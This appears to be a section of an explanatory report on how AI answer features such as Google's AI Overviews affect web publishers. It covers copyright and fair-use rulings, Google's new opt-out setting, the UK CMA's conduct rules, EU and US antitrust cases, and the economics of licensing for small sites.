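Google uses the same crawler for ordinary search and for AI Overviews, so a site that blocks the crawler disappears from both.

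### What copyright protects

Copyright lets a publisher refuse some uses of its text even if the publisher can't stop a program from reading it. Copyright protects the wording of the ski magazine's comparison, but not the fact that Alder's policy covers closed slopes. An agent that copies three paragraphs therefore carries much greater legal risk than one that reads eight pages and reports the facts in its own words.

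American copyright rulings on AI have mostly concerned training. In June 2025, a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic's training of its models on books it had bought was fair use, but that its keeping of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion over the pirated books, or about $3,000 a book. Days after the first ruling, another judge in the same court ruled for Meta but suggested that authors could win a similar case by showing that AI-written books hurt their sales.

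A federal appeals court has upheld Thomson Reuters's copyright win against Ross Intelligence, Abu-Fadel reports. Ross had used material from the Westlaw legal database to train a competing research tool. Answer agents also compete with the pages they read, so the ruling should help publishers. But Ross's tool found existing legal texts and didn't write new ones, so the ruling may not apply to agents that write their own answers.

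Publishers have a better argument against agents that fetch a page and summarize it. The US Copyright Office said in a pre-publication report in May 2025 that such use is less likely to be transformative, an important part of fair use, when the output summarizes news articles instead of linking to them. The report is advisory, so courts don't have to follow it.

Dow Jones, a News Corp company, is testing the point in its case against Perplexity. In 2025, a New York court refused to dismiss the case or move it to California. *Great Disappearance Acts*, by Friedmann (2026), examines the case and considers other claims website owners might make, including unfair competition and unjust enrichment. Those claims matter most where an answer uses facts that cost a lot to gather, because copyright is weakest there.

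### Why publishers hesitate to opt out of Google's AI features

On 3 June 2026, Google announced that it was testing a setting that lets website owners leave its AI features but stay in ordinary search. According to the help page for the setting, called *Search generative AI control*, if a site opts out, AI Overviews and AI Mode no longer link to it or use its content in answers. Its ordinary ranking doesn't change. The setting doesn't affect AI training, which site owners control separately through Google-Extended.

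Google first offered its generative AI controls for Search to some British site owners, and people in the United States have since reported seeing them, according to Herdl's *Search generative AI controls rolling out beyond the UK*.

A publisher that opts out by itself gains very little. Google warns on its help page that content from other sites will still appear and may resemble the publisher's own. If the ski magazine opts out, Google can write its AI Overview from a rival's comparison, and the overview will still sit above the magazine's link. The magazine could also lose the visits it gets from links inside the overviews, which are about 8%, or 2,400, of the 30,100 visits a month it still gets from affected searches. If every site that covers ski insurance opted out, Google might have nothing to summarize, and the magazine could regain 19,900 visits.

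| Who opts out | Effect on the magazine's monthly visits | Effect on its ad income |
|---|---|---|
| Only the magazine | up to 2,400 fewer | up to −$42 |
| Every relevant site | up to 19,900 more | up to +$349 |

Publishers would therefore gain by leaving together, but competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree on a boycott. Insurers also want Google to cite them, so they would probably stay.

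Opting out becomes riskier as people move to AI Mode. The magazine would keep its place in the ordinary results below an AI Overview, but it would not appear in AI Mode.

Publishers that opt out of AI Overviews also risk losing payments. Google has reportedly threatened to exclude them from its pilot deals, according to *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* (Tobitt, 2026). Speakers at a London conference in June nevertheless urged publishers to experiment. Once Google allows opt-outs page by page, a publisher could test the effect on traffic by opting out a random half of its articles and comparing them with the rest.

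### The United Kingdom's rules

Google introduced the setting while Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) was preparing to require one. The regulator had found in October 2025 that Google had "strategic market status" in search, which allows it to set rules for the company. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), published on 3 June, covers anyone who puts content on the web, from newspapers to hobbyists. Google has to:

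- let publishers withhold their content from AI answers and from the training of its AI models, without showing them less favorably in ordinary results
- tell publishers how users respond to their content in AI features
- credit sources clearly and accurately, with a way to reach them

Google must eventually let publishers opt out page by page. The ski magazine could then withhold its expensive comparison but not its snow reports. Google told the CMA that such a control would take nine months to introduce and require crawling pages repeatedly. The CMA saw no evidence that the control would require more crawling.

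Publishers didn't get everything they wanted. They can't opt out of AI Mode while staying in AI Overviews, because the CMA thought many separate settings would be too complicated. Google doesn't have to remove what its models have already learned, and it can still get a withheld page from an open-source dataset. The CMA considered making Google use a separate crawler for AI, but chose the settings instead.

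The rules don't require Google to pay publishers. Some publishers told the CMA that AI Overviews were too prominent for them to leave, and asked it to work on fair payment terms sooner. Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, wrote to a parliamentary committee in July 2026 that if the rules didn't secure "a fair exchange of value", it would take further measures, including work on payment for content. A low number of opt-outs wouldn't by itself show whether the rules work, because publishers might stay either because they are happy with the terms or because they are afraid to leave.

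### The European and American cases

The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December 2025 over concerns that Google used publishers' content for AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them properly or letting them refuse, according to European Interest's *Commission investigates Google for possible anticompetitive conduct in online content use*. The case also covers YouTube videos and the possibility that Google gave itself access to content that rival AI developers can't get, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes* (2025). The Commission has no legal deadline for finishing the investigation.

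American publishers have lost in court so far. In March 2026, Judge Mehta, who had earlier found Google's search monopoly illegal, dismissed a suit by the owners of local newspapers in Arkansas and Mississippi. He ruled that the owners lacked standing and hadn't plausibly shown that Google had monopoly power in online news, according to Law360's *Google Defeats News Publishers' Antitrust Suit Over AI Tools* (2026).

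On 30 September he dismissed two stronger cases, from the education company Chegg and from Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*. Their main theory was "reciprocal dealing", in which a company makes customers give it something in return for its services. PPC Land's *Penske Media says Google's forced choice broke longstanding web bargain* describes a filing in which Penske argued that publishers had always let Google use their pages in exchange for visitors, and that Google now used its monopoly to demand material for AI answers as well.

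Mehta found no such exchange. He wrote that publishers expected Google to send them visitors, but that "an expectation is not an agreement" (Rao, 2026, *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*). This is central to the publishers' complaint, because much of the web relied on income from visitors that Google had never promised to keep sending.

The result surprised some observers. At a hearing, Mehta had spoken of AI features built "on the backs of the publishers", and Search Engine Journal thought that Penske's case might survive. In his ruling, Mehta expressed sympathy for publishers but wrote that antitrust law can't replace legislation. Chegg and Penske can appeal, and the ruling leaves copyright claims open.

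The European investigation could end differently even on the same facts, because EU law forbids a dominant company from imposing unfair trading terms. American antitrust law mostly prohibits conduct that harms competition, and it generally allows a monopolist to insist on terms that favor it.

### The AI companies' case against paying

Google says it already gives publishers valuable traffic. Its spokesperson José Castañeda told the Columbia Journalism Review that Google sends "billions of clicks to sites across the web" every day and that AI Overviews make people search more. Google does send those clicks, but in Agarwal and Sen's experiment any extra searches did not make up for the clicks lost.

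Google also argues that AI Overviews are a lawful improvement to its product, as The Fashion Law's *Google Says AI Overviews Aren’t Anticompetitive in Bid to Dismiss PMC Suit* (2026) reports, and that it doesn't have to index anyone on the terms they prefer. This argument has some merit. Google has answered some questions on its results page for years, and a rule that every improvement must preserve other companies' traffic would have prevented it from showing weather forecasts there.

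Google told the CMA that publishers could free-ride too, by letting it use their pages in answers to keep their visitors while refusing to help train the models behind those answers. It also complained that the rules would restrict it more than its AI rivals. OpenAI and Perplexity don't have to offer British publishers the same settings, although publishers can block their crawlers without leaving Google.

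A charge for every page would also affect AI companies unequally. An answer based on eight pages costs 0.48 cents with Google's small model, and paying publishers another 1.1 cents would more than triple that. Google could cover the charge with ad revenue, but a new company with no ads and few subscribers might not be able to. Flat licenses are even harder for small companies, because a publisher has little reason to negotiate with a company that can offer only a few thousand dollars.

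### The sites that payments miss

The hobbyist who runs the guide to fishing reels has almost no chance of getting a license. Suppose the guide used to get 10,000 visits a month from search and has lost 60% of them, the average loss for small sites in Chartbeat's figures. It would be losing about $105 a month in ad revenue, which is less than a lawyer would charge to read the contract.

Pay per crawl needs no negotiation, but AI programs would have to fetch about 77,000 of the guide's pages a month, at 0.14 cents each, to make up the $105. The hobbyist could charge more, but an agent looking up a reel's weight can get it from the manufacturer for free.

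Small sites might do better by negotiating together. The RSL Collective, the nonprofit behind the RSL standard, wants to negotiate for its members as music societies do for songwriters. It would probably have less leverage, though, because a bar that plays songs without a license clearly infringes copyright, while an agent that reports a fact, such as a reel's weight, probably doesn't.

Many of the people who write what agents read have no website of their own. Google agreed in early 2024 to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its discussions, according to Reuters. The money goes to Reddit, and a user who posts advice there on which fishing reels survive salt water gets none of it.
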